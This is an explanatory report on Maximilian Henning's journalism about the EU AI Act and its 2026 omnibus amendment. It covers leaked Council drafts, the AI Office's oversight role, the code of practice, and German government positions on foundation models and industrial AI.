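# Maximilian Henning's reporting on EU and German AI policy

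## Maximilian Henning's career and the law he covers

Maximilian Henning is a German journalist in Brussels who has covered technology for Euractiv, a news outlet on European Union politics, since July 2025. Before that he freelanced mainly for the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org and for Tagesspiegel Background, a specialist policy briefing from the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. Much of his work covers the AI Act, a law the EU adopted in 2024 that sets stricter duties for riskier uses of artificial intelligence. He has also reported on German AI policy and on digital sovereignty, the ability of European states and firms to run their technology without depending on foreign suppliers.

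Henning is a news reporter whose articles mostly relay what documents contain and what officials, politicians and companies argue. He has stated his own opinions only in a few social media posts.

### From data journalism to Brussels

An undated biography from the European Data Journalism Network lists Henning's data journalism for SWR, the public broadcaster of south-western Germany, and bylines at EUobserver, a Brussels news site, and iafrikan.com, which covers technology in Africa. It describes the SWR work in the present tense, alongside his freelance writing, so the SWR work did not necessarily come first.

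Henning has lived in Brussels since 2023, according to *Maximilian Henning*, a profile from ZEVEDI, a German research centre on digitalisation. That year, the EU institutions negotiated the final text of the AI Act, and he covered the negotiations for netzpolitik.org. He joined Euractiv about nineteen months after the deal, so other reporters wrote Euractiv's stories about the 2023 talks.

In June and July 2024, Henning was journalist in residence at ZEVEDI, where he worked on the digital euro, a planned electronic form of central bank money that people could use for everyday payments. He wanted to find out what the European Central Bank, commercial banks, payment companies and each national government wanted from the project. The residency produced four articles for netzpolitik.org between 2 and 17 July 2024. One covered how much privacy the governments would allow, and another covered how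 conservatives in the European Parliament were stalling the plan. In September he spoke about the digital euro at a festival in Hamburg.

On 2 July 2025 Henning (2025) announced on Mastodon that he was starting as a tech reporter at Euractiv. He said he would cover the digital single market (the EU's effort to remove national barriers to online trade), start-ups, AI, open source and cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier he was still promoting a freelance piece for netzpolitik.org about an internal document on EU funding for open-source software.

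### Two outlets with different aims

The European Press Prize calls netzpolitik.org "a media outlet for digital civil rights" in *Sebastian Meineck*, a profile of another of the site's journalists. The site asks readers for donations, with a banner promising to keep at it where others give up. Its commitments show in how it described the AI omnibus, a law that delays and amends parts of the AI Act, which negotiators agreed on in May 2026. Denis Glismann and Köver (2026) wrote in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that the EU wanted to "aufweichen" (soften) the Act. National governments used "simplify and streamline" in the title of their press release on the law's adoption, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) carries as *Artificial Intelligence*.

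Euractiv organises its coverage by policy area, from farming and health to defence and tech, and publishes in English, German, French and Spanish. Its technology team also produces *The Tech Brief*, a weekly podcast on European tech politics and policy. Euractiv aims to keep people who follow EU policy informed about what is coming, while netzpolitik.org reports from a commitment to rights online. Moving from one to the other may well change which stories a reporter picks and how he words them, but it doesn't affect whether a draft law he has obtained is genuine.

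### The opinions he has stated himself

On 31 January 2025, while still a freelancer, Henning publicly agreed with a call for more reporting from Brussels. He wrote that, unlike national capitals, "the EU actually still has a bit of power left", but that too few people were watching it and the city needed more journalists. He had a personal interest in this opinion because he earned his living reporting from Brussels.

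Three weeks later he launched a tracker on his personal website for articles that call an event a "wake-up call for Europe". He credited the idea to Jörg Lau, a German journalist, and asked for suggestions, especially in languages other than English. He did not say in the post whether he agreed with the articles.

Henning gives no view of his own on AI risk in his posts from January to December 2025. On 10 November, he reported on a group of scientists who wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission. His post opens with their advice not to predict next year's AI from what technology executives say, and this advice could be mistaken for his own if quoted carelessly.

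### How the AI Act sorts uses by risk

The AI Act regulates uses of AI more than the technology itself. The same image-recognition software might carry no special duties when it sorts holiday photographs but heavy ones when it helps the police identify a suspect. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk.

The law bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the mass collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. Police also may not use live facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions such as searching for a missing person. The omnibus added the ninth ban, which applies from December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

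Below the bans come high-risk AI systems, the part of the law that politicians have fought over most in the past year. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission describes two ways for a system to fall into this class:

- It serves as a safety component in a product that already has its own EU safety law, or is such a product itself. Software that steers a surgical robot is an example.
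- It has a purpose that appears on a list of eight sensitive areas, among them hiring, education, credit, policing and migration.

Industrial AI, meaning AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices, is also the subject of the German dispute over the AI Act. Manufacturers of these products must already comply with product safety law, and the Act adds a second set of requirements.

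A company that wants to sell a high-risk system must first put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements in areas such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity. For some systems, an independent body must carry out the check. The company must also enter the system in a public EU database and report serious incidents. Those who use the system have duties too. Employers, for instance, must tell staff before introducing one at work, and people can demand an explanation if a high-risk system helped make a decision about them that has legal effects.

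For the third level, the law mainly requires that people know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. All other AI, which is most of it, carries no extra duties.

General-purpose AI models such as GPT-4 fit badly into this scheme, because a model that can draft a poem or screen job applicants has no single use to classify. These models, usually called foundation models in the 2023 debate, therefore have their own rules. Developers must document how a model works, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risks" if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, which are basic computer calculations. The Commission can lift this presumption for a model that is not among the most advanced, or designate a smaller model as posing systemic risks. Developers of models with systemic risks must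 also test them for dangers such as help with chemical or biological attacks, reduce the risks they find, and protect the models from theft and tampering.

A voluntary code of practice from 2025 gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and nearly 1,000 interested parties took part. Developers who don't sign have to prove compliance by other means. Companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, and up to €35 million or 7% for banned practices, whichever is higher in each case.

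### What the AI Office does

National authorities supervise most AI systems. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and the omnibus has widened its remit. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the office now has sole charge of AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can demand information, inspect companies remotely or on site, and recover its costs from those that break the law. The EEAS lists exceptions for which national authorities remain responsible, including law enforcement, border management, courts and financial institutions.

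The duties on model developers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, the day Euronews published *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can now demand access to the most advanced models. A few days before the powers began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. That figure excludes the rest of the AI Office, but it is still a small team for examining the products of some of the world's richest companies.

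### How a trilogue works

The Commission proposes EU laws. The Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which represents national governments, amend and adopt them. Each works out its own version of the text, and the two then negotiate a joint version in a closed trilogue, with the Commission taking part. Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, written for the Parliament's research service, that a trilogue cannot start until both the Parliament and the Council have a position.

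On 19 November 2025, the day the Commission proposed the omnibus, Henning predicted "new months of debate in Council and especially in Parliament". Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) reported in February that members of Parliament had disagreed about industrial AI and about how broadly to define high risk. The Council agreed its negotiating mandate on 13 March 2026 and Parliament followed on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, according to Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026).

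Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 6 May. Such a deal has no legal force, because only the full Parliament and the Council can adopt a law. It usually holds because the Council promises to approve the text if Parliament adopts it. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that national ambassadors confirmed the text on 13 May and authorised a letter to Parliament making this promise. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the text on 16 June. The Council adopted it on 29 June, according to the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026).

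Once such a promise exists, any amendment in the public vote would reopen the whole deal, so the text rarely changes. Negotiators make the main decisions in private in the months before the vote, so a leaked draft from that period is more useful to a reporter than attending the vote itself.

### The timetable, and why it moved

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI in products. They depended on technical standards, which set out in detail what, for example, adequate human oversight involves in practice. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were due to deliver these by August 2025 but missed the deadline. Many countries were also late setting up their supervisory authorities. The European Commission argued that companies needed more time.

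Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* explains that the Commission originally wanted the rules on high-risk AI to start once standards and guidance were ready, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and Council made these the fixed starting dates, hoping to make the law more predictable. This gave companies certainty but removed the chance of protecting the public sooner if the standards were ready early.

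The Official Journal of the European Union published the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, on 24 July 2026. It entered into force three days later, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reported. The following sequence, from the original proposal onwards, draws on these sources and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | Step |
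|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a trilogue deal on the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models apply |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the AI omnibus |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council adopts the omnibus, after Parliament's vote on 16 June |
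| 27 July 2026 | The omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban applies |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products |

The omnibus makes an exception for machinery, removing it from the AI Act's direct scope and letting the Commission add AI safety requirements to the separate law on machines.

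Orrick points out that a stand-alone system already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its maker substantially modifies it afterwards. A CV-sorting program that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside those rules as long as its design remains much the same. Systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

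## Leaked drafts and internal notes on the AI Act

Since 2020, Henning has filed about 145 requests for unpublished EU documents through AsktheEU.org, a website for making such requests under EU transparency law. Twenty of these, from 2021 and 2022, concern subjects such as private security companies and money laundering. The EU institutions granted three of the twenty in full and refused eight. Several of his stories on the AI Act are based instead on drafts and notes that he or his outlet obtained during the negotiations or just after they ended.

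### The Council's list of December 2023

Soon after the trilogue deal on the AI Act, Henning's *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* ("The member states' wish list") published the changes that the Council had demanded during the talks. Most concerned Article 5, which contains the bans. At their first meeting, the negotiators had apparently settled their dispute over foundation models, which France, Germany and Italy wanted to regulate less. The second meeting was about policing, where Parliament wanted more bans and the governments wanted more exceptions.

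netzpolitik.org printed the list in full beneath the article, so readers can check his account against it. Its heading is "Prohibitions – final deal", but it was nothing of the kind, since Parliament answered with a list of its own.

Some software sorts people into groups by biometric data, such as their faces or other physical traits. Parliament wanted to ban this for sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, political opinion and sexual orientation, unless those people had agreed beforehand. The Council wanted an exception where the characteristic had "a direct link with a specific crime or threat". The article's introduction mentions automatic sorting by ethnicity without the Council's condition, but the body explains it.

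The first reports of the compromise, which described it as a win for Parliament, were right about the main rule. The final Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer someone's race, beliefs, union membership or sexual orientation, and the Council's exception is gone. But the ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data, such as sorting pictures by hair or eye colour, an example given in the Act's preamble. Nor does it cover "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Police can therefore still categorize some biometric data, and how much may depend on how courts read that phrase.

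Parliament's text banned most uses of emotion recognition, software that infers feelings from a face or voice. Henning noted that many researchers strongly doubt that it works. The Council wanted to ban it only at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the compromise as first reported, it was legal outside work and education.

The final Act follows the Council's version, including its exception for medical and safety uses, which makes this the governments' clearest win of the three items. Other uses count as high-risk. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026) explains that those who use such a system must also inform the people exposed to it. This duty does not apply to systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crimes.

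Parliament wanted police to get a court's permission before running facial recognition on recorded video. The Council wanted to allow such searches under stricter rules by classing them as high-risk, and to make users notify the authorities. Henning reported that the two sides had apparently agreed to permit searches for people already convicted or suspected of a serious crime, but nobody had yet said which crimes counted as serious.

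The final text of the Act dropped the word "serious", so Article 26 lets police search recordings for a person convicted or suspected of any criminal offence. Police need approval from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review, and they can request it up to 48 hours after they start. They need no approval to identify a possible suspect for the first time based on facts directly linked to the offence. This authorisation rule is a weaker version of the one Parliament had asked for. Untargeted searches with no connection to a crime, a threat or a missing person remain illegal.

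### The governments' reasons and the criticism

The list consists of draft legal text, so it includes the governments' reasons only where they are part of a clause. They wanted live facial recognition in public places to find victims of abduction and trafficking, to prevent terrorist attacks and to catch people suspected of serious offences. An annex listed 19 such offences, from terrorism and murder to arson and the smuggling of cultural goods. The final Act lists 16 and omits computer crime, arson and the smuggling of cultural goods. In urgent cases, the Council wanted police to be able to start using facial recognition before asking a judge for approval, provided they asked within 48 hours. The Act shortened this to 24 hours.

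Other clauses protect the secrecy of police work. The Council wanted police and migration authorities to register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database, and to keep "sensitive operational data" out of various reports. The Act provides for the non-public section.

Henning's article does not discuss two further demands by the Council. The Council proposed removing two uses from the high-risk list: software that searches large data sets for hidden patterns in crime, and software that checks whether travel documents are genuine. Neither is on the list in the final Act.

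AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that studies how automated systems affect people's rights, criticised the demands in the article. Angela Müller said the governments apparently wanted to promote some of the most foolish systems imaginable, while Parliament had clearly opposed systems incompatible with fundamental rights. She acknowledged that the compromise banned far more than the Commission's original proposal, but saw many loopholes and exceptions. Her colleague Matthias Spielkamp expected officials to decide some questions only in the technical drafting that followed, and the changes to the rules on recorded video support his prediction.

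Parliament was also divided. Henning, drawing partly on Euractiv's reporting, wrote that the liberal negotiator Dragoș Tudorache and Iratxe García Pérez, leader of the Social Democrats in Parliament, had apparently supported the Council's demands for a time. García Pérez's party was in government in Spain and wanted the talks to succeed. Brando Benifei, Parliament's chief negotiator and also a Social Democrat, apparently resisted.

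### The September 2025 note

Less than a year after the Act entered into force, governments were discussing how to loosen it. In June 2025, Bertuzzi reported for the regulatory news service MLex that ministers had heard calls to pause parts of the Act (*EU countries asked for their wish-list for 'simplification' of digital rules*, 2025). Most countries had stayed silent because they had not had time to agree on a position at home.

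On 22 September Henning posted that governments would say the next day which parts of the Act they wanted to "simplify". He based this on a Council discussion note that Euractiv had obtained. The article's web address describes it as an exclusive about "Danes" asking for wish lists. Denmark then held the Council presidency. The post shows that the presidency was collecting requests, but not what any country asked for.

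At a round table on the same day, some governments called for the high-risk rules to be suspended because the technical standards were late, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. They wanted any pause to be "limited and targeted, as opposed to open-ended". MLex's *Danish proposals to simplify EU digital rules include AI law requirements delay* (2025) reports that the Danish government's proposals, dated 14 October, included a one-year pause.

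### The draft omnibus of November 2025

On 6 November Henning reported that he had the AI part of the Commission's planned omnibus. Posaner (2025), Euractiv's managing editor, shared his post. According to the post's preview, headlined "Commission is eyeing further centralising AI oversight", the AI Office would gain more powers. In a second post that day, Henning wrote that the draft had "no word yet" on whether the EU would delay the high-risk rules.

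MLex also had an early draft, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *Planned EU AI Act changes to include centralized enforcement, regulatory tweaks*, described the same shift of power to the AI Office. That draft also contained wider exemptions for "small mid-caps" (companies just too big to count as small or medium-sized), a new legal basis for processing sensitive data, a grace period for labelling AI content and lighter registration duties. Two newsrooms reported the same central change on the same day, which is good evidence that the plan was real.

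Thirteen days later, the Commission published its proposal, which included the delay. Armangau reported for Euronews in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that the rules for uses such as sorting CVs and assessing loan applications would start sixteen months later than planned. Two days before the proposal, Uuk (2025) had written in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* that observers expected a one-year delay.

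Henning wrote only that there was "no word yet" of a delay, which the draft supported. The draft showed what one version of the Commission's text contained on 6 November. Officials might already have chosen a delay without writing it in, and anyone who took the omission as a refusal would have been proved wrong within two weeks.

Some of the final law differed even from the published proposal. The 2024 Act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. The proposal, in a copy from the Council of the EU, would have made this a task for the Commission and governments instead. The adopted text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), still obliges companies to act, but only to promote such knowledge. The ban on "nudify" apps was not in the proposal. The help for small mid-caps survived, as did the legal basis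 for companies to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

The delay drew mixed and fairly predictable reactions. TIC Council, which represents the firms that check products against the Act, told Armangau that the system could not fully work until the overdue national authorities were in place. The consumer organisation BEUC called the package deregulation almost entirely for the benefit of big technology companies. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay but wanted more, including a higher computing threshold for models that pose systemic risks. Laura Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, made what seems the best point against the delay. She said in Tech Policy Press' *What's Driving the EU's AI Act Shakeup* that the problems behind it were "both foreseeable and avoidable"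 and that people would go unprotected in the meantime.

### What central oversight changes

The Commission's original AI Act proposal of 2021 left enforcement to national authorities, with a board to coordinate them. Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU's AI Rulebook* reports that Benifei and Tudorache later proposed an AI Office to handle cross-border cases. The 2024 Act gave the office oversight of general-purpose models and let it supervise systems whose developer had also built the underlying model, though national authorities kept a role in supervising those systems. The omnibus makes the office the sole supervisor of most of those systems.

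For example, a company that builds a chatbot on its own model and sells it in all 27 member states now answers to the AI Office instead of facing a possible inquiry in each country. A recruitment firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model still deals with its national authority.

Supporters of centralised enforcement want to avoid 27 interpretations of one law. The European Parliament and Council of the EU give a similar reason in the omnibus, warning against overlapping supervision and inconsistent enforcement. Two industry groups, CCIA Europe and Digital Europe, also supported some centralisation, according to Creatives Unite's *EU Moves to Strengthen AI Watchdog While Curbing Its Powers*, which summarises a Euractiv report on a Council compromise text from February 2026. The late start by many national authorities strengthens the case, since an existing central office can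 enforce the law where national authorities are not yet in place.

Governments were warier of the omnibus as a whole. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* describes 226 pages of their comments and amendments from February 2026, and their growing wish to regain control over the most sensitive points. The AI Office's independence is also in question, because it is part of the Commission, which has its own trade and diplomatic interests, and companies or foreign governments that want leniency need to persuade only one institution.

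Capacity is the more immediate problem. The office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a reply by Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. They must now also handle the office's wider remit.

The adopted law kept the central idea of the November draft. Its exceptions include law enforcement and border management, which the Council had worked to protect in its 2023 list.

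In extreme cases the office can now order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. But the Future of Life Institute reports that the office has said it will still rely mainly on technical talks with developers and use its formal powers when talks fail. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

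### Who signed the code of practice

Henning had been at Euractiv for eight days when the Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025. Other reporters reported who signed it.

The code covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission and the AI Board, on which national governments sit, endorsed it. On the board, Belgium voted against the code over copyright concerns, as Belga News Agency's *Belgium votes against EU AI code of conduct amid copyright concerns* reports.

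Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the European Commission's AI code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the list, although some of the best openly available models come from China.

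Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signing the code was expected to bring lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Some companies signed without enthusiasm. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reported that Google criticised the code's effect on European competitiveness in the same blog post that announced its signature.

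Signatories including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also joined a task force led by the AI Office on how to put the code into practice, as MLex's *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* reports. Meta refused to sign that code but later signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which has 190 signatories, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

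## German governments and parties on the AI Act

Germany has asked for a lighter AI Act under two governments. In November 2023, Olaf Scholz's coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and liberals opposed binding rules for the developers of foundation models. Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat who has governed with the Social Democrats since May 2025, wanted to take industrial AI out of the Act. Henning gave the first dispute one paragraph in his netzpolitik.org article on the Council's list and covered the second for Euractiv as it happened.

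### The push on foundation models in 2023

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules on foundation models, which few people outside the industry then knew about. The law firm Taylor Wessing described how the rules grew over the next two years. The Council first wanted duties for models that companies might use in high-risk systems. In June 2023 Parliament proposed duties for every foundation model, whatever its use. By late October negotiators seemed to be settling on two tiers. Under a Council draft of 5 November, all developers would have to document what their models could and could not do and show that they complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to assess systemic risks and accept audits.

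Four days later Germany, France and Italy turned against the plan in a Council working group. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The three governments wanted developers to regulate themselves through a code of conduct, with no binding duties or penalties.

Their main reason was competition. Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral feared that strict rules would hold them back as they tried to catch up with American companies that had far more computing power, money, data and staff. Aleph Alpha had recently secured funding commitments of $500 million. Opponents of the plan also made the legal argument that a separate set of tiers for models amounted to a "regulation within regulation", since the Act sorts uses of AI by risk.

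The competition argument is weak against the two-tier plan. Taylor Wessing pointed out that the stricter duties would have fallen mainly on the leading developers, most of them outside Europe. Aleph Alpha and Mistral would have faced these duties only if they had caught up. The legal argument is better, but in practice a firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model may know little about how the model works, even though it is responsible for the tool. The Council draft addressed this by requiring some developers to give such firms the information they need.

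The negotiators also had little time, because the last planned trilogue was on 6 December and a European election was due the following June. A long argument over models could have sunk the whole law. Henning wrote after the deal that some observers had feared this outcome. He reported, without giving terms, that the negotiators had apparently agreed on the models at their first meeting.

The three governments gave way in the final Act, which places binding duties on model developers in two tiers. These duties follow the outline of the Commission's compromise of 19 November, which kept the tiers and proposed measuring systemic risk by computing power at first. The governments did get a code, which Aleph Alpha and Mistral both signed, but it does not replace the law.

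### Wildberger and the wish list of 2025

Before they formed the next German government, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats were already discussing how to make the Act more "innovation-friendly", according to a memo leaked to Euractiv and reported by Sifted, a news site on European start-ups. German AI start-ups supported this. The leak came before Henning joined Euractiv.

Merz's government created a ministry for digital affairs and gave it to Karsten Wildberger, a businessman with no career in politics. He ran the parent company of the electronics chain MediaMarkt until 2025 and joined Merz's party in the month he became minister, according to his official ministry biography, BMDS's *Dr. Karsten Wildberger*. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #84* reports that after a hundred days in office, his ministry said it was talking to the Commission about avoiding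 too much AI regulation. In heise online's interview *Federal Digital Minister*, Wildberger said he could not understand why Europe burdened young companies with so many rules before they had built a product.

In October 2025 the government sent Brussels more than ten pages of requests, after weeks of negotiation among its own ministries. The most important was a one-year delay to the high-risk rules, which Wildberger had first proposed some months earlier. heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* describes several others:

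- The government wanted to abolish the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which certain users of high-risk systems must work out beforehand whom a system could harm.
- It wanted the exemption for research to cover tests under real-world conditions.
- It wanted to judge whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risks by more than the computing power used to train it.
- It wanted to extend a concession for companies with fewer than ten employees to those with up to 249.

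heise objected that training a model always counts as research and development, so a wider research exemption could empty the law of content. It also warned that the last request would free 99% of EU companies from many of their duties. That seems too strong, because the article in question, Article 63, only lets very small firms run a simpler quality-management system and leaves their other duties in place.

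MLex's *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act* reports that Wildberger's ministry made the same main requests. The omnibus postponed all the high-risk rules by a year or more, so Germany got at least as much delay as it wanted.

On 5 December, after the Commission had proposed a delay, Henning reported that Wildberger had "played the role of lead hawk" that day on further simplifying EU tech rules. In the post announcing his article, Henning wrote that some countries backed Wildberger and others urged caution, but he didn't name them. The post is about tech rules in general, so it doesn't show what Wildberger said about the AI Act. The article's web address refers to "simplification hawks" in the Council who "smell blood".

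Web and news searches found no article by Henning on Germany's AI supervisory authority or on the German law to implement the Act. *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Hausding, 2026) listed that law for debate in the Bundestag, the German parliament, on 11 June 2026.

### Merz's plan for industrial AI

By spring 2026 the main German demand had changed. Governments and Parliament agreed on the delay, and the argument was now about whether the high-risk rules should apply to industrial products at all.

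The dispute was about an annex to the Act that lists EU product-safety laws in two sections. Makers of products covered by Section A, such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, must follow both the product law and the AI Act's high-risk rules. The high-risk rules do not apply directly to products covered by Section B, and any requirements for AI have to come through the product law. Moving a law from one section to the other is a small change to the text, but it decides whether, for example, software that stops a robot arm when a person comes close has to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

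On 19 April, at the Hannover Messe, Germany's largest industrial fair, Merz promised to push for less AI regulation in the EU and, "where possible, to exempt industrial AI" from rules that he compared to a straitjacket (Rinke and Burger, 2026, *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*). He argued that industrial AI needed more freedom than consumer AI because it would raise productivity and cut costs.

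The European Parliament supported Merz. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), its press release on the negotiating position it adopted in March, states that obligations could be "less stringent for products governed by sectoral laws". In the talks, Parliament proposed moving every law in Section A to Section B. The strongest support came from the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group that includes Merz's party.

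Supporters of the move complained that double regulation meant extra paperwork for manufacturers such as Siemens and Bosch. Siemens told Politico that the reform had to end this. Digital Europe, a technology industry association that wanted the change, put the unnecessary compliance costs at up to €31 billion in comments to Bracy for *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*.

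Opponents replied that the change would split one law into many. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the original Act, warned of "twelve separate compliance logics". The TÜV Association represents German testing and inspection companies, which have a stake in how the law organises testing. It expected a long gap in regulation followed by a patchwork of standards, as heise online's *Blockade in Brussels* reported, and thought Europe would lose the chance to set a global benchmark for trustworthy AI. Laura Caroli, who advised Benifei during the negotiations, feared for the European standards that companies were already preparing for.

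The two sides were partly talking about different things. If a product law already contains requirements for AI, applying the AI Act as well duplicates them. If it doesn't, moving the law to Section B removes the only detailed requirements for AI until somebody writes new ones. Double regulation is therefore a good argument for changing the rules product by product, but a weak one for moving all twelve laws at once.

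Several governments opposed the full move, among them Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands and Hungary, according to Agence Europe. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, said his country favoured "simplification, but not deregulation".

### The failed trilogue and the Social Democrats' letter

Negotiators met on 28 April for what was supposed to be the final trilogue. They gave up after twelve hours, early on the 29th. Both sides had already agreed on new dates for the high-risk rules, but they couldn't adopt those dates without a deal on the rest of the omnibus. If they failed again, the rules for stand-alone systems would take effect on 2 August, as originally planned.

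Henning then reported that Merz lacked the support of his own coalition. The day before the trilogue, the Social Democrats in the Bundestag had sent a letter titled "VERY URGENT! Trilogue on AI Digital Omnibus". The fullest public summary of Henning's article, in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, says they wrote to their own party's members of the European Parliament. Another summary, CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*, says the letter went to German members in general.

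The letter urged its readers to oppose any weakening of the Act's "horizontal" approach, meaning one set of rules for all industries. The Social Democrats argued that exemptions for particular sectors would create inconsistent rules and gaps in protection, especially for consumers. They also argued that the changes would help foreign companies more than European ones. Neither summary explains this last claim, which contradicts Merz's argument that the exemption would make European industry more competitive.

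The letter probably changed few votes in Brussels, where the Social Democrats in the European Parliament already opposed the exemption. It matters more as evidence that Merz's speech was not the settled view of his coalition in Berlin. Because it came from the party's parliamentary group, it does not show that Social Democratic ministers had objected inside the government. The Social Democrats had also led the government that resisted rules for foundation models in 2023, and they were now defending the Act against their own coalition's chancellor. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because the first concerned the developers of models and the second concerned the safety of products.

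Germany's official request was also narrower than Parliament's. On 30 April, a day after the talks collapsed, EU telecommunications ministers met informally in Cyprus. There, Markus Richter, a state secretary in Wildberger's ministry, recommended that "industrial regulation" should move but "that the rest remain in Section A". Under his proposal, toys and lifts would stay under the AI Act.

### The Greens' accusation against the centre-right

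Henning also reported on the Greens, who blamed the failure on the EPP. According to Bracy's one-sentence summary of his article, party members criticised an alliance between the EPP and the right for delaying the negotiations. In Greens/EFA's own statement, *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right*, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch negotiator for the group, called the delay a "German EPP coup together with the far right". She said it served the technology lobby and "a handful of German companies who are lagging behind". According to the statement, Merz and Ursula von der Leyen gave the orders, and Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen herself proposed the two-week break.

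Other Greens objected that the delay put the planned ban on "nudify" apps at risk. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiated for the group on civil liberties, said the EPP had put exemptions for companies ahead of protecting women and children. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, accused Merz of holding the legislative process hostage.

Arba Kokalari, the Swedish EPP politician who led the talks for Parliament's internal market committee, blamed the Council. She said Parliament had given her a strong mandate to simplify the Act and that the governments had to show they were serious about cutting bureaucracy.

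The word "coup" is hard to justify, because Parliament had adopted its position by a huge majority a month earlier and Kokalari was defending part of it. The Greens have a better case on tactics, because a negotiator can settle for less than her mandate and the August deadline was close. They are the only source for their claim that Merz gave orders. He campaigned publicly for the exemption, but that doesn't prove he told anyone to stop the talks.

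### The deal on machinery

The third trilogue ended in a deal early on 7 May, after nine hours. Kokalari said Parliament had wanted to move twelve laws but the Council had agreed to move only the one on machinery, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. She called it "a major battle" and denied that the concession was for Germany alone, saying that companies in many countries had complained. Agence Europe describes the concession as a response to "a key demand from Germany".

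The Commission has until 2 August 2028, the day the high-risk rules start for AI in other products, to add AI requirements to the machinery law. If it misses that deadline, makers of toys and lifts will face AI requirements before makers of machines do, leaving machinery with the gap that the TÜV Association warned about.

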